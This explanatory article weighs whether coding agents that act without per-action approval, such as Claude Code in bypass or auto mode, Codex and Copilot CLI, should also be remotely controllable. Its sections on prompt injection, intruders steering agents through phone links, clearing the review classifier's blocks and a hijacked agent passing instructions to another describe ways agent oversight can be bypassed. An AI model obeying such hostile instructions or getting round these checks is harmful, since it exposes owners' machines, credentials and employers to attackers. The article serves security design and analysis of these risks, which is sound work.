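# Should an AI agent that acts without approval be open to remote control?

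## What an agent's autonomy and its control channel are

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or using other software. Many agents write code for developers. The leading products let an agent work for hours without stopping for permission, and let the developer follow and steer it remotely from a phone or browser. People disagree about whether one agent should have both features at the same time.

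A developer might start Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on her own laptop late one evening to move an old codebase to a newer version of its programming language. She runs it in bypass mode, in which almost every action runs without a check. She turns on remote access, scans the QR code in the terminal with her phone and goes to bed. At two in the morning she opens the link, sees that the agent is stuck on the billing module, types "leave billing, do the rest" and goes back to sleep. Until breakfast, the agent installs packages, deletes files and runs scripts with her access to the machine. The agent is unattended, meaning that nobody approves its actions one by one and nobody is watching.

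Neither acting without approval nor remote control is unusual for coding agents. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, and the self-driving company Nuro leaves research agents running overnight, though in a stricter mode. Control from a phone is a standard feature, and Anthropic's *Remote Control* suggests starting a task at a desk and continuing it from the couch. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an equivalent, which became generally available for Mac and Windows machines on 25 June 2026, according to the OpenAI changelog quoted in mcp.directory's *Codex Remote* (2026).

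### What runs without asking

How much an agent does on its own depends first on its permission mode, the setting that determines which actions it may take without asking. Claude Code has six modes, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists what each one allows.

In manual mode, at the cautious end of the range, the agent reads files freely but needs per-action approval for most actions that would change a file, run a shell command or reach the network. A person accepts or refuses each one. Accept-edits mode also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without asking, and run a few common commands there to create, copy, move and delete files. Actions outside the folder and most other commands still need approval. People who choose this mode intend to review the changes afterwards.

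Two modes fall outside this range. In plan mode, the agent explores and writes a proposal, but normally can't make edits until a person approves the plan. "Don't ask" mode allows only actions that need no approval in Manual mode or that the owner approved in advance, and immediately refuses all others. It suits unattended automated jobs, so an agent can run with no human present and still have very little freedom.

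In auto mode a second model, the classifier, takes the person's place. It checks most shell commands and network operations before they run, but most reads and edits inside the project folder go ahead without it. Anthropic's long list of actions the classifier blocks by default includes downloading code and running it, sending sensitive data to outside addresses, and deploying to production. The list also includes launching another agent with approvals switched off and opening a tunnel that makes a local service reachable from the public internet. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts to a person resume. Anthropic warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety". Snowflake's *Permission modes*, which covers a similar mode in its CoCo agent, says more bluntly that auto mode is not a security boundary, because its decisions are probabilistic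 and the classifier can make mistakes.

Bypass mode drops the reviewer too. Some safeguards remain, including rules the owner has written and a prompt when the agent tries to delete a critical location such as the home directory. In the terminal, that prompt refuses the deletion after two minutes without an answer, so that an overnight run can continue. The owner has to enable the mode when launching the session. Anthropic states that it gives "no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions". The company recommends it only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines, where the agent cannot damage the host, but the developer with the laptop ignored that advice.

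On 14 August 2026 Anthropic changed the built-in default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from Manual to auto mode. From version 2.1.283, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan. *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese developer forum, dates the change for all plans to an update of 25 September. Sessions still start in Manual mode if a script launches them or if the organisation has the configuration for US health-privacy law. In script-launched runs, Claude Code denies any action that would have needed approval. Otherwise, when a person installs Claude Code and keeps the default settings, a model now reviews the agent's riskier actions.

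OpenAI has kept a person in that role by default. *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks. In this mode, Codex edits files and runs routine commands in the current workspace but pauses before using the internet or leaving the workspace. In the desktop app, the looser modes appear in the menu only after users turn them on in the settings.

OpenAI's *Codex* separates two controls that the word "autonomy" tends to blur together. The sandbox is an operating-system boundary that limits what an agent's commands can touch, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. A user can change either alone. With auto-review, Codex's version of auto mode, a second agent answers the requests that would otherwise wait for a person, but the sandbox boundary stays the same. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a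 permission grant". Full access removes both the boundary and the approval prompts, which makes it the counterpart of bypass mode. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), before auto-review existed, Codex users had to choose between frequent approvals and full access with little oversight.

The same mode label can mean different things in different products. According to Open WebUI's *Approvals and plan mode*, "auto" in the chat interface lets the agent explore but not change anything on disk until the user agrees. When the same interface controls Claude Code, "auto" selects accept-edits mode, which lets the agent change files without asking.

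### Who can reach the controls

A control channel is any route by which instructions, approvals or changes to its settings reach the agent. Its exposure depends on how many people and programs can reach it and how much they must prove before they can use it.

The narrowest channel is the terminal on the machine itself, which anyone at the keyboard can use. A loopback port is the next narrowest. A port is a numbered address on which a program listens for connections, and loopback is a network address that only programs on the same machine can reach directly. Any program on the machine can therefore try to connect to the agent, including untrustworthy ones. If the agent listens on the local network instead, any device on the office or home Wi-Fi can try to connect.

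The phone link in the story instead uses a relay, a server that both the controller and the agent connect out to, so the laptop opens no port. In Anthropic's version, Claude Code registers with the company's servers and keeps checking them for work. When the phone connects, the servers pass messages between it and Claude Code. The session appears in the owner's account, so a stranger who copied the link she scanned would still need her login. OpenAI's *Remote connections* also describes a relay, for which the phone and the computer must use the same ChatGPT account and workspace.

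A session link, a web address that opens a running agent session, can also contain the credential needed to enter it. This is usually a bearer token, a secret string that gives access to whoever holds it. If someone forwards the link to a colleague, that colleague can enter the session, and so can anyone who later reads the colleague's messages. Group chats similarly widen access to an agent. Anthropic's Claude Tag takes part in Slack channels, and Anthropic lets each channel configure how it participates, but the channel's members change over time.

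The most exposed control channel is a port open to the whole internet. OpenAI tells users not to expose Codex's server directly on a shared or public network, and to reach remote machines through a virtual private network.

These steps can't be strictly ranked by exposure. A relay can be reached from any country, but using it requires an account. A port on a home network can be reached only by the dozen or so devices on that network, but they may not need to log in. Which is more exposed depends on how strong the account's password is and whether the other devices on the network can be trusted.

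### What a channel lets its holder do

"Remote control" bundles five rights that a designer could hand out separately.

The first right is to watch the agent. A connected phone shows the Claude Code conversation and file changes as they happen. Watching alters nothing on the machine, but the watcher can see source code and any secret that passes through the conversation. The second right is to stop the agent or one of its background tasks. Someone who misused this right would mostly waste work or leave a job half done.

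The right to approve means answering the agent's permission prompts. OpenAI sends the phone approval requests for commands, file changes, network access and connected tools, and some answers cover more than one request. The right to instruct means giving the agent new work or correcting its course. The last right is to change the permission mode, which affects how often anyone has to approve an action.

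How much power each right gives depends on the mode. In Manual mode, an intruder who can only instruct the agent can do little, because someone else must approve the resulting commands. In bypass mode, almost nothing needs approval, so instructing the agent is close to typing commands on the machine. Claude Code does not let a phone user run a shell command directly. A line that would run one in the terminal reaches the agent as an ordinary message. In bypass mode, this restriction gives little protection, since the agent can run the command itself.

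The rights also overlap. In Anthropic's auto mode, a user's message can clear some of the classifier's blocks if it names the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, so whoever may instruct the agent also holds part of the right to approve. A plan prompt can combine approval with a change of mode. In a session launched with bypass mode enabled, one of the answers both accepts the plan and switches to bypass mode. However, a user cannot change the agent's mode by asking it in chat, and the phone app offers Manual, accept-edits and plan modes for a Remote Control session but neither auto nor bypass.

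### Channel and content, identity and permission

Text reaches an agent in two ways: through the control channel and through the material it reads while working, such as web pages, documentation, bug reports and the output of commands. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts hostile instructions in that material, hoping the agent will follow them as if its owner had typed them. The attacker doesn't need access to the control channel, so even the strongest login on the developer's phone would not have protected her agent if it had opened a web page containing such instructions at three in the morning.

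Software can partly separate the two routes. When Claude Code sends an action to the auto-mode classifier, it includes the user's messages but leaves out the contents of files and web pages, so hostile text in them cannot manipulate the classifier directly. The agent doing the work still has to read that text. A group chat makes the routes harder to separate, because a message from another member may be an order or just something to read, and the agent has to tell which.

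A second distinction is between authentication, which establishes who is at the other end of the channel, and authorisation, which determines what they may do. Anthropic's optional Trusted Devices setting, still in beta, is a form of authentication. It requires an enrolled device and a sign-in no more than 18 hours old, which the user can renew with a face scan, a fingerprint or a passkey. This makes an impostor less likely but does not change what the owner can do. The phone app's lack of a bypass option is a limit on authorisation, because it applies even to a user whose identity is not in doubt. So is Anthropic's change of 9 November 2026, which stopped connected devices from moving a session to another folder. A bare bearer token provides weak authentication, since possession is the only proof required, but a designer can still limit what it authorises, for example by making a link that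 only allows watching.

### Where the two ranges meet

Set against each other, permission modes and exposure give a map of the disagreement.

| Who can reach the channel | Manual or accept-edits mode | Auto mode | Bypass mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and programs on the same machine | Little dispute | Little dispute; Claude Code's default | Anthropic recommends it only in isolation |
| Devices on the local network | Little dispute if there is a login | **Disputed** | **Disputed** |
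| The owner's account, through a relay | Little dispute | **Disputed** | **Disputed** |
| Holders of a link, members of a group chat | Depends on who may approve | **Disputed** | **Disputed** |
| Anyone on the internet | Against OpenAI's advice | Against OpenAI's advice | Against OpenAI's advice |

Much of the auto-mode column depends on whether a reviewing model counts as a check. Someone who thinks it does will treat a phone link to an agent in auto mode much like a phone link to an agent in Manual mode. The relay row depends on how much one trusts an account login to keep strangers out.

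In practice, the way a person controls an agent can affect how much autonomy they give it. TechFinitive's *How to remote control ChatGPT Codex from your phone* reports that approval prompts sometimes fail to appear in the mobile app, so a job stalls until someone returns to the desk. Full access, the mode with the fewest prompts, avoids these stalls, so a person away from the machine has a reason to choose it for convenience. TechFinitive recommends full access only on a computer set aside for AI tasks.

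An interlock keeps a machine out of a bad combination of states by making one state impossible while the other holds. For example, a microwave oven won't heat while its door is open. Deliberately disabling an interlock, such as by taping down the door switch, is an override. Coding agents already have a few interlocks. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start in bypass mode under the root account, which has full control of the system, unless it detects that it is inside a sandbox. The warning that appears the first time someone uses bypass mode is a weaker safeguard, because the user accepts it once and later sessions skip it.

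There are four positions on the disputed cells. The first is to bar the combination with an interlock, so that the developer could have her overnight run or her phone link but not both. The second is to let her choose the mode and to secure the connection, for instance by pairing, a one-time procedure that ties a particular device to a particular computer. The third is to run the agent in a sandbox where it can do little harm, on the expectation that hostile instructions will eventually get through, either by the channel or by a web page. The fourth is to keep remote access as a way to stop the agent, on the grounds that without it an agent that goes wrong overnight would continue until morning.

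## The case for barring unattended agents from remote control

The case for a bar starts from the point that instructing an agent in bypass mode is close to typing commands on its machine. Anyone who can send it a message such as "copy the customer database to this address" can get it to do nearly anything it has permission to do. On the developer's laptop, the agent has nearly all the permissions she has, so it can read her files, use the access keys stored there and push code to her employer's repositories.

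An intruder also gains the agent's skill. Someone who reaches a coding agent can ask for "any cloud credentials on this machine" in plain English and let the agent search, without knowing which commands to type or where the valuable files are, as they would have to in an ordinary remote terminal. The answers return through the same channel, so the intruder can read them and adjust the next request, which someone who plants malicious instructions in a web page usually can't do. The model may refuse a request that looks malicious, but much of what an intruder needs, such as reading a configuration file or copying a folder to a new server, is also ordinary work, and the request arrives under the owner's name.

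The owner can also do damage by accident. Anthropic lets a phone user pick a session by name from a list, and a session that nobody has named or used yet gets an automatic name such as "myhost-graceful-unicorn". A developer with three agents running could type "drop the old tables" into the wrong one. In Manual mode the approval prompt would give her a chance to notice the mistake, but in bypass mode the agent would drop the tables without asking.

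A user may combine Remote Control with bypass mode without deciding to. Claude Code has a setting that connects every interactive session to Remote Control as it starts, and Anthropic describes no exception for bypass mode. Someone who turned the setting on months ago and now launches an agent in bypass mode has both. An interlock would stop her at launch, whether or not she remembered that remote access was on.

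### Risk as a product

The formula p × q × L gives the expected loss for a year and shows how much each feature contributes to it. Here p is the probability that an outsider manages to instruct the agent in that year, q is the probability that a harmful action runs once the outsider has asked for it, and L is the loss if it runs. The table illustrates the arithmetic with made-up figures, with L set at $50,000.

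| Set-up (illustrative figures) | p | q | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass mode with remote access | 1% | 95% | $475 |
| Approval at the machine, with remote access | 1% | 5% | $25 |
| Bypass mode without remote access | 0.05% | 95% | $24 |
| Bypass mode, remote access with a stronger login | 0.1% | 95% | $48 |

The 5% is the chance that a person at the keyboard accepts a harmful command by mistake. Without remote access, p is still above zero, because someone could sit down at the laptop or trick the developer into installing a hostile program.

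The main argument for an interlock is that giving up either feature cuts the expected loss by about 95%, so the developer has to give up only one and can choose which. The $25 figure holds only if approvals must be given at the machine, because an intruder who also receives the prompts can accept them himself.

The three numbers aren't independent, although multiplying them makes them look that way. An intruder can try more than once, and if each attempt had a separate 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be 64%. A person at the keyboard would probably grow suspicious well before the twentieth strange prompt and disconnect the laptop. When an agent runs unattended in bypass mode, nobody is alerted, so the intruder can keep trying until morning, and L can grow with each hour.

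On these figures, cutting off the phone saves the developer about $450 a year, or $4.50 a run if she runs an agent overnight a hundred times a year. She might gladly pay that to avoid waking up to a job that got stuck at two in the morning. The case for making the rule compulsory is stronger when the loss falls on her employer or its customers, who get none of the convenience. With a stronger login, the saving shrinks to about 24 cents a run, so the argument depends heavily on how often strangers get into the channel.

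The case for a bar also depends on how much of the danger comes through the remote channel. Suppose there is an additional 2% chance each year that hostile text in web pages and software packages hijacks the agent. Bypass mode with remote access then costs $1,425 a year. Giving up remote access reduces this to $974, while giving up bypass mode reduces it to $75. If an interlock let the developer choose which to give up, and she kept bypass mode for her overnight run, about two-thirds of the risk would remain.

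### Designs for an interlock

The bluntest design is for the agent to refuse to start when its owner requests both bypass mode and remote access, so that she has to resolve the conflict while she is still at the keyboard. Besides its check for the root account, Claude Code already refuses bypass mode in any session started with an option called "restricted". But a check at launch misses later changes. The owner could start in Manual mode, connect her phone and then switch to bypass mode, so the program would need to repeat the check whenever the mode or the connection changes.

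The program can start the session and fall back to Manual mode instead of refusing. Claude Code does this when someone asks for auto mode on a model that doesn't support it. For an overnight job, the fallback is safe but wastes time, because the agent stops at the first command that needs approval and waits until the developer returns in the morning. If the program doesn't announce the change, she won't learn until then that the session never ran in the mode she asked for.

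A third design keeps the session in its current mode and hides the less restrictive modes from remote users. This prevents someone from remotely switching a supervised session to an unsupervised one, much as a key switch on an industrial controller requires a person at the device. It does not change a session that was already in bypass mode when the phone connected.

Designers can refine this by letting remote users lower the agent's autonomy but not raise it. An owner who sees something odd can then restore approvals remotely, though an intruder can also stall the job by choosing a stricter mode. The design needs modes with a clear order from strict to loose, and Claude Code's only partly have one. For instance, "Don't ask" mode allows less than Manual mode with a willing approver, yet it runs with no human present.

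Finally, the agent can keep acting without approval and stay connected, but hold each remote instruction until a person at the machine releases it. The remote user can still watch. When nobody is at the machine, this has the same effect as barring remote instructions, so the sleeping developer could leave the agent running overnight and check on it remotely, but she couldn't redirect it.

### What Claude Code blocks

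Anthropic released Remote Control on 24 February 2026. The next day, in *Claude Code Remote Control* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison reported trying to start it in bypass mode. The program accepted the bypass flag, but the flag appeared to have no effect, and he had to approve every new action. The program seems to have fallen back to Manual mode without warning. This was a single test of a day-old feature that also gave him repeated server errors, so it can't show whether Anthropic intended the behaviour or had not yet connected the flag.

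The current version of that command, which runs as a server that waits for connections and starts sessions on request, is stricter. If the owner types one of Claude Code's general flags before the command, Anthropic has the program refuse to start and name the flag, unless dropping the flag is known to make no difference to what the sessions can do. A bypass flag there should therefore stop the server from starting. The same rule covers a flag that loads a settings file, so it is meant to prevent flags from being silently dropped, not to block bypass mode specifically.

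An owner at the keyboard can still choose how the server's sessions begin. She can add a permission mode after the command, such as accept-edits mode, which is Anthropic's example. Since 9 November 2026 she can also supply a settings file for every session the server starts. If the file changes, no new session starts until she restarts the server, so someone who edits it overnight can't quietly alter later sessions. It is unclear from Anthropic's changelog entry whether a bypass default in that file would take effect.

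The app on a connected phone has no auto or bypass option, and the owner must enable bypass mode at launch. A thief holding the developer's unlocked phone therefore can't use the app's menu to switch a session she started in Manual mode to bypass mode. He can still choose accept-edits mode, so Claude Code does let a remote user raise autonomy by one step.

Anthropic lets mobile users change settings through the app's menu or by typing a configuration command with a setting's name and new value. It is unclear from the command's description whether it can change permission settings. If it can, an interlock that only hides menu items would fail.

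Anthropic sets a different limit for cloud sessions, which run on remote infrastructure instead of the owner's laptop. In these sessions, the app does offer auto mode if the organisation allows it and the model supports it, but it still does not offer bypass mode. One possible reason is that less is at stake on a cloud machine that holds only one project's files than on a laptop with years of saved logins, but Anthropic does not explain the difference.

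### Settings that arrive with a project

A developer who downloads a shared code project also downloads any Claude Code settings saved in it. If those settings had no limits, a hostile project could put the agent in bypass mode and connect it to the remote service as soon as she opened the folder, without her choosing either.

Claude Code ignores requests for bypass mode or auto mode in a project's settings file. If the file asks for bypass mode, the terminal session starts in Manual mode. If it asks for auto mode, the session may still start in auto mode because that is now the built-in default. In the first week of August 2026, Anthropic also stopped project settings from turning on automatic connection to Remote Control (Anthropic, 2026). Even before then, the connection used the developer's own account and so gave the project's authors no access to her session, but it did leave her agent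 more exposed without her asking for it.

A project file can still turn automatic connection off, even if an administrator has turned it on. Similarly, in the settings for messages between agents, a project file can require an extra approval but can't remove one. These settings apply the lower-but-not-raise design to files instead of phones, so anyone can reduce the agent's exposure, but only the owner or an administrator can increase it.

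Each rule applies to only one feature. An owner who enables both bypass mode and automatic connection in her own settings file gets both. The rules protect her only from other people's choices.

An organisation's administrators can go further and block either bypass mode or Remote Control through settings that users can't change. Remote Control is off by default on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans. For organisations that have the configuration for US health-privacy law, Anthropic makes Remote Control unavailable but keeps both auto and bypass modes available.

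### The combination that remains

None of these rules stops an owner from putting a connected session into bypass mode herself. According to Anthropic's documentation from September 2026, the phone app normally shows the session's current permission mode, including auto mode set at the terminal. But the session never reports bypass mode to Anthropic's web service, so when someone switches to it at the keyboard, the app keeps showing the earlier mode.

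The developer in the earlier story could launch her agent with bypass mode enabled but not yet active, connect her phone while the app shows Manual, then switch to bypass mode and go to bed. At two in the morning the phone still shows Manual. If she then sends a vague instruction such as "clean up whatever is blocking billing", she may expect the agent to ask before it deletes anything, but it will usually delete without asking.

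The missing label also weakens the remote controls that Claude Code does provide. If the app shows Manual while the agent is in bypass mode, the user has no reason to choose Manual from the menu or word her instructions more carefully, as she might if she saw the true mode. Before version 2.1.202, sessions that connected from a terminal reported no permission mode, and the app could show the wrong one for any of them. Anthropic has since corrected the display for every mode except bypass, which has the fewest checks.

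Claude Code therefore restricts raising an agent's autonomy remotely, but autonomy that someone has already granted at the keyboard continues after the phone connects. The changes to Remote Control that Anthropic listed on 9 November 2026 don't alter this.

Auto mode is routinely combined with remote control, because it is the default and a session stays in it when a phone connects. Barring all unattended agents from remote control would therefore mean cutting off phone access to Claude Code as most people now install it, unless a reviewing model counts as a substitute for a person.

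The protection from the classifier that reviews the agent's actions depends on the attacker's route. The classifier is meant to catch actions that go beyond the user's request or seem to come from hostile content. An intruder on the control channel writes the request himself, so he can ask for the harmful action directly. He can clear some of the blocks by naming the dangerous detail, though Anthropic keeps others in place whatever the user writes. If the classifier let through one harmful action in five, the illustrative loss with remote access would be $100 a year, compared with $475 for bypass mode and $25 for approval at the machine. The true rate could be much higher for an intruder who poses as the owner than for a hostile web page.

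### Messages between agents

Claude Code comes closest to a full interlock in a different feature, which since early August 2026 has let one session send text to another session belonging to the same person. For example, an agent that has just changed a database can warn the agent whose code depends on it. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* describes settings that let the owner accept, hold or refuse incoming messages. If she sets none, how Claude Code handles a message depends on the permission modes of the two sessions.

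To decide whether a message from another session needs a person's approval, Claude Code separates sessions that bypass permission prompts from all others. Auto mode and accept-edits mode count among the others. Plan mode counts as bypassing in an interactive terminal session where bypass mode is available, because Claude Code doesn't enforce plan mode's usual blocks there. Claude Code holds a message to a bypassing session for a person's approval unless the sending session also identifies itself as bypassing. Any other session receives messages freely, except from senders that identify themselves as bypassing.

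The receiving terminal shows who sent the held message and a preview of it. By default, Claude Code drops the message if nobody answers within five minutes. Overnight, the hold therefore works as a bar, because the developer is asleep and the bypass-mode agent never receives the message. If a background session has no terminal attached, however, Claude Code keeps the question open until someone attaches and has had the full five minutes to answer.

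Here the receiving agent's autonomy determines whether an outside instruction gets through, as the argument for a bar requires. But the test relies on what the sending session reports about itself, and it lets the least supervised agents instruct each other freely. If a web page hijacks one overnight agent in bypass mode, that agent can pass instructions to another in the same mode with no person in between. The second agent may be on a different computer, because messages can travel between machines through Anthropic's servers and arrive over the Remote Control connection. An owner can require approval before any message leaves her machine, even in bypass mode, but she has to turn that requirement on.

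The owner can also easily override the hold by setting incoming messages to "accept", which Anthropic tells owners to do for an automated worker that should take messages with nobody present. If she puts this in her personal settings, it applies to every session she runs, including ones she later launches in bypass mode for other reasons.

A message from the developer's phone is never held this way. Claude Code tells the receiving model that a message from another session did not come from the user, and such a message can't answer a permission prompt. What she types on her phone is treated as her own words, so it can answer one. A note from her second agent, running on the same laptop under the same login, therefore faces a check that a message typed on a phone across the world does not. This is reasonable if the login reliably shows that she is holding the phone, which the optional Trusted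 Devices setting makes more likely.

### How Copilot CLI divides autonomy

GitHub's Copilot CLI, another coding agent that runs in a terminal, has separate controls for what the agent may do and how long it keeps working. Its "allow all" option, the counterpart of bypass mode, lets the agent use every tool, file path and web address without asking. Autopilot mode keeps the agent working from step to step until it finishes the task, meets a problem it can't get past or reaches a limit the user has set. GitHub says that if the agent doesn't have full permissions, autopilot automatically denies any action that needs approval.

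GitHub's *Remote control for Copilot CLI sessions now generally available* (2026) announced on 18 May that users can control sessions from phones and browsers. The remote user must be signed in to the account that started the session, and can then send prompts, answer permission requests, approve plans, cancel the current work and switch modes. Autopilot is one of these modes, according to GitHub's *Remote control CLI sessions on web and mobile in public preview*. Slash commands, which are typed instructions to the program itself, are "not currently available" remotely. GitHub gives `/allow-all` as an example.

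A remote user can thus make the agent more persistent but can't use that command to widen its permissions. This separation is useful because an intruder who switched a session with limited permissions to autopilot would get an agent that kept working but still refused the actions he most wanted. He would do better to leave it in interactive mode and approve its requests himself. The restriction shouldn't be taken as a considered rule about unattended agents, since it covers slash commands as a group and GitHub says only that it applies "currently".

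Owners can get around the restriction on `/allow-all` at the terminal, as they can in Claude Code. Someone who starts Copilot CLI with full permissions and then turns on remote control can instruct the agent from her phone, and it will act without asking for approval. In April 2026 GitHub also described a menu that appears when a user enters autopilot without full permissions. The menu recommends enabling all permissions. GitHub does not say whether remote users who switch to autopilot see the same menu, but if they do, withholding `/allow-all` from them achieves very little.

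Copilot CLI also gives remote users less ability than Claude Code does to reduce an agent's autonomy. Entering `/allow-all` a second time does not withdraw the permissions it granted, even at the terminal. A remote user who regrets granting them can cancel what the agent is doing, but she can't use that command to make it ask for approval again.

GitHub offers remote control only for interactive Copilot sessions, so nobody can remotely steer an unattended run that a script launched with its prompt on the command line. The restriction is easy to get around, because an interactive session in autopilot with full permissions can do the same work and allows remote control.

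GitHub lists permission bypass and remote control as independent settings for companies that use Copilot. In June, GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced a way for administrators to stop Copilot CLI and VS Code from skipping permission prompts. In July, GitHub's *Limit remote control to managed devices* (2026) announced that they could disable remote control on particular machines, or require the remote user to sign in through the company's login system. A cautious administrator could block bypass mode for everybody, or turn off remote control on the machines where people run agents unattended. The second option would require her to keep track of those machines, and the software would not detect an unattended agent started on another one.

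### What a complete interlock would require

Anthropic could build a full interlock from mechanisms Claude Code already has. When an administrator disables auto mode centrally, a session running in auto mode leaves it as soon as it receives the setting. When an organisation stops allowing Remote Control, Claude Code disconnects an interactive session from the service and lets the work continue locally. Since Claude Code can end auto mode or a remote connection partway through a session, it could in principle end either one whenever the other came on.

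An interlock that stops an agent from acting without approval while under remote control could either return the agent to Manual mode or refuse the connection. Refusing the connection is safer. If the agent returned to Manual mode each time a phone connected, an intruder with the developer's login would receive its permission requests and could approve them himself. Refusing the connection keeps him out altogether, though it also keeps out the developer when she has a good reason to connect.

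The program would also have to check at times other than launch. Both products restore remote access when a user resumes a conversation that had it, so a developer could resume yesterday's supervised session with full permissions today and have both features at once. The check would also have to run when a plan prompt combines approval with a switch to bypass mode.

Even then, the interlock would cover only the channels that the agent can detect. Developers have long used SSH to open a terminal on another computer, and Anthropic explains how to keep Claude Code running on a remote machine after an SSH connection closes. Commands typed over SSH reach Claude Code through an ordinary terminal, so a developer who found her phone app barred could install an SSH client on the same phone and steer a bypass-mode agent with it. If she set it up carefully, she might be no worse off than before. But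 if she opened a port to the internet with a weak password, she would have replaced a channel that required an account with one that any stranger could try to log in to.

This could undo the benefit of a bar. Suppose strangers have a 5% chance each year of getting into such a home-made connection, five times the rate in the table for ordinary remote access. Each developer who builds one then has an expected loss of $2,375 a year. If more than about one in five of the developers who lost the phone link built one, the average loss would be higher with the bar than without it.

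## The case for securing the connection and leaving autonomy alone

A developer who would open her own port if she lost the phone link is safer with an official connection that is hard to break into. The second position therefore focuses on securing the login. On this view, if Anthropic or OpenAI can be confident that the person on the phone is the owner, she should be able to do whatever she could do at her desk. She chose the permission mode, and she remains responsible for the machine after she goes to bed.

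Administrators have long secured remote access to computers without limiting what the user can do. They protect an SSH connection to a server with keys, and someone who logs in over it gets the same files and privileges as they would at the server's keyboard.

On the made-up figures used earlier, including the risk from hostile text, an agent in bypass mode costs $998 a year with a stronger login and $974 with no remote access. Banning the phone link would save the user only $24 a year more than the stronger login does, and she would lose the phone link. This assumes the stronger login keeps out nine intruders in ten, which depends on how the login works.

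### Permissions that stay with the host

OpenAI applies the principle in Codex. The phone sends prompts, approvals and follow-up messages, while the connected computer, or host, provides the files, credentials, plugins and signed-in websites. OpenAI states that the host's sandbox, security controls and action approvals "still apply to the connected session". *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026), OpenAI's 14 May announcement of the phone feature, likewise says that permissions stay on the machine where Codex operates.

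This gives the owner one set of permissions to get right. A company that confines Codex to the project folder on its laptops doesn't need a second policy for phones, and neither an employee nor a thief can escape the restriction by using a phone.

Full access carries over in the same way. Suppose a developer selects it at three in the afternoon, while she is watching the terminal. At midnight it is still on, but she has stopped watching. OpenAI sends screenshots, terminal output, file changes and test results to her phone, so she can check the work closely. A login can't show whether she has looked at any of it before she types "carry on".

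The principle also fits the phone app better than it fits programs that connect to Codex directly. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* describes the interface through which code editors and other programs control the agent. A connected program can start a conversation with the approval policy set to "never", change the sandbox policy for a single request, or edit the owner's configuration file. It can also run a shell command with full access, regardless of the conversation's sandbox policy. The login provides most of this interface's defence, because anyone who gets past it can choose the agent's level of autonomy.

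### How a phone reaches Codex

According to OpenAI's *Working on your phone*, the owner starts a connection at the computer by turning on control from other devices in the desktop app's settings, and the app shows a QR code. When she does this, the computer requests a pairing code from OpenAI's servers and receives one with an expiry time. The programmer Anton Panasenko describes this step in his notes on changes to Codex's source code, collected in Navigara's *Anton Panasenko* (2026). A server with no screen can instead print a short code for the owner to type into her phone. The blogger Daniel Vaughan reports in *Codex Remote from Beta to GA* that this code works once and lasts five minutes.

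Scanning the code opens ChatGPT on the phone. The owner confirms that the phone and computer are using the same account and workspace, then completes any second login step her company requires. OpenAI's release notes of 25 June 2026, reproduced in Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), describe the pairing as one-to-one, so a second phone needs its own scan.

The host then connects outward to the relay and has to identify itself. Until a change dated 28 May, it did this with the owner's ChatGPT access token. It now uses a separate, short-lived token that works only for the remote connection. Codex keeps this token in memory and saves only identifying details to disk, so a thief who copies the saved file doesn't get a working credential. The host asks for a new token five minutes before the old one expires.

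When the owner types "skip the billing tests", the message goes from her phone through the relay to Codex on the computer, which treats it as her instruction. If the agent needs permission for something, it sends a request back to her phone by the same route, but an agent with full access never needs permission.

She can later list the devices allowed to control the computer and revoke any of them, even while remote access is off. The list shows when each device last connected but not its location, so she couldn't use it to spot a phone connecting from a country she has never visited. ChatGPT also has a page for managing active logins, but it excludes Codex's command-line sessions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* (2026), so after a theft she may need to check more than one place.

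Remote access can also stay on after the owner stops needing it. Codex allows pairing while remote control is off, because pairing authorises future connections. Since a change dated 12 June, remote control normally stays on after a restart, unless the program that turned it on asked for a temporary connection. An owner who wanted to use remote control from her phone for one evening therefore has to remember to turn it off. Administrators can force the feature off, and Codex then rejects every remote-control request and does not connect to the relay.

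### Who can read and write on the relay

An owner who connects through a relay has to trust the company that runs it. Ordinary web encryption stops eavesdroppers on the Wi-Fi from reading the messages, but the relay decrypts each one before passing it on. End-to-end encryption prevents this because only the phone and the computer have the keys.

Vaughan describes the Codex phone link as end-to-end encrypted through Noise, a framework for setting up encryption keys. OpenAI's published code supports a narrower claim. On 15 June OpenAI (2026) made Noise the default between the program that directs the agent and a separate remote machine that executes its commands. Vaughan's earlier blog post, *Codex CLI v0.141.0* (2026), also places the encryption on that link, which is separate from the phone's connection. In its announcement, OpenAI calls the relay "secure" and says it also keeps session state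 in sync wherever the user is signed in, which is easier to build if the relay can read that state. Until OpenAI says that the phone link is end-to-end encrypted, an owner should assume that the company can read it.

Anthropic is more explicit about Claude Code. Remote Control encrypts messages with TLS, the web's standard encryption, and uses several short-lived credentials, each for one purpose. While Remote Control is connected, Anthropic stores the transcript on its servers, including the owner's messages, Claude's replies and a record of the tools Claude used.

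Keeping data secret from the provider matters less here than in a messaging app. Remote Control works only when Claude Code gets its model directly from Anthropic, so the company's servers already receive the code the agent reads and generate the commands it runs. Forgery is a bigger concern, because an intruder who gained control of a relay could send instructions in its users' names to every connected computer in one night.

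The expected-loss formula does not distinguish between scattered break-ins and a single failure that affects every owner. A 0.1% yearly chance of a break-in gives each owner the same expected loss whether a thousandth of owners have their passwords stolen every year or the relay fails for everyone once in a thousand years. The second kind of failure would be far worse for society, and better passwords would not prevent it. An interlock would limit the damage, because no agent in bypass mode would be connected. End-to-end encryption in which the computer rejects any message that lacks the paired phone's key would also limit it, and would let the owner keep both remote control and bypass mode.

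### How a session link works

Claude Code and Codex require an account. A session link containing a token is more convenient because anyone who receives the link can use it immediately.

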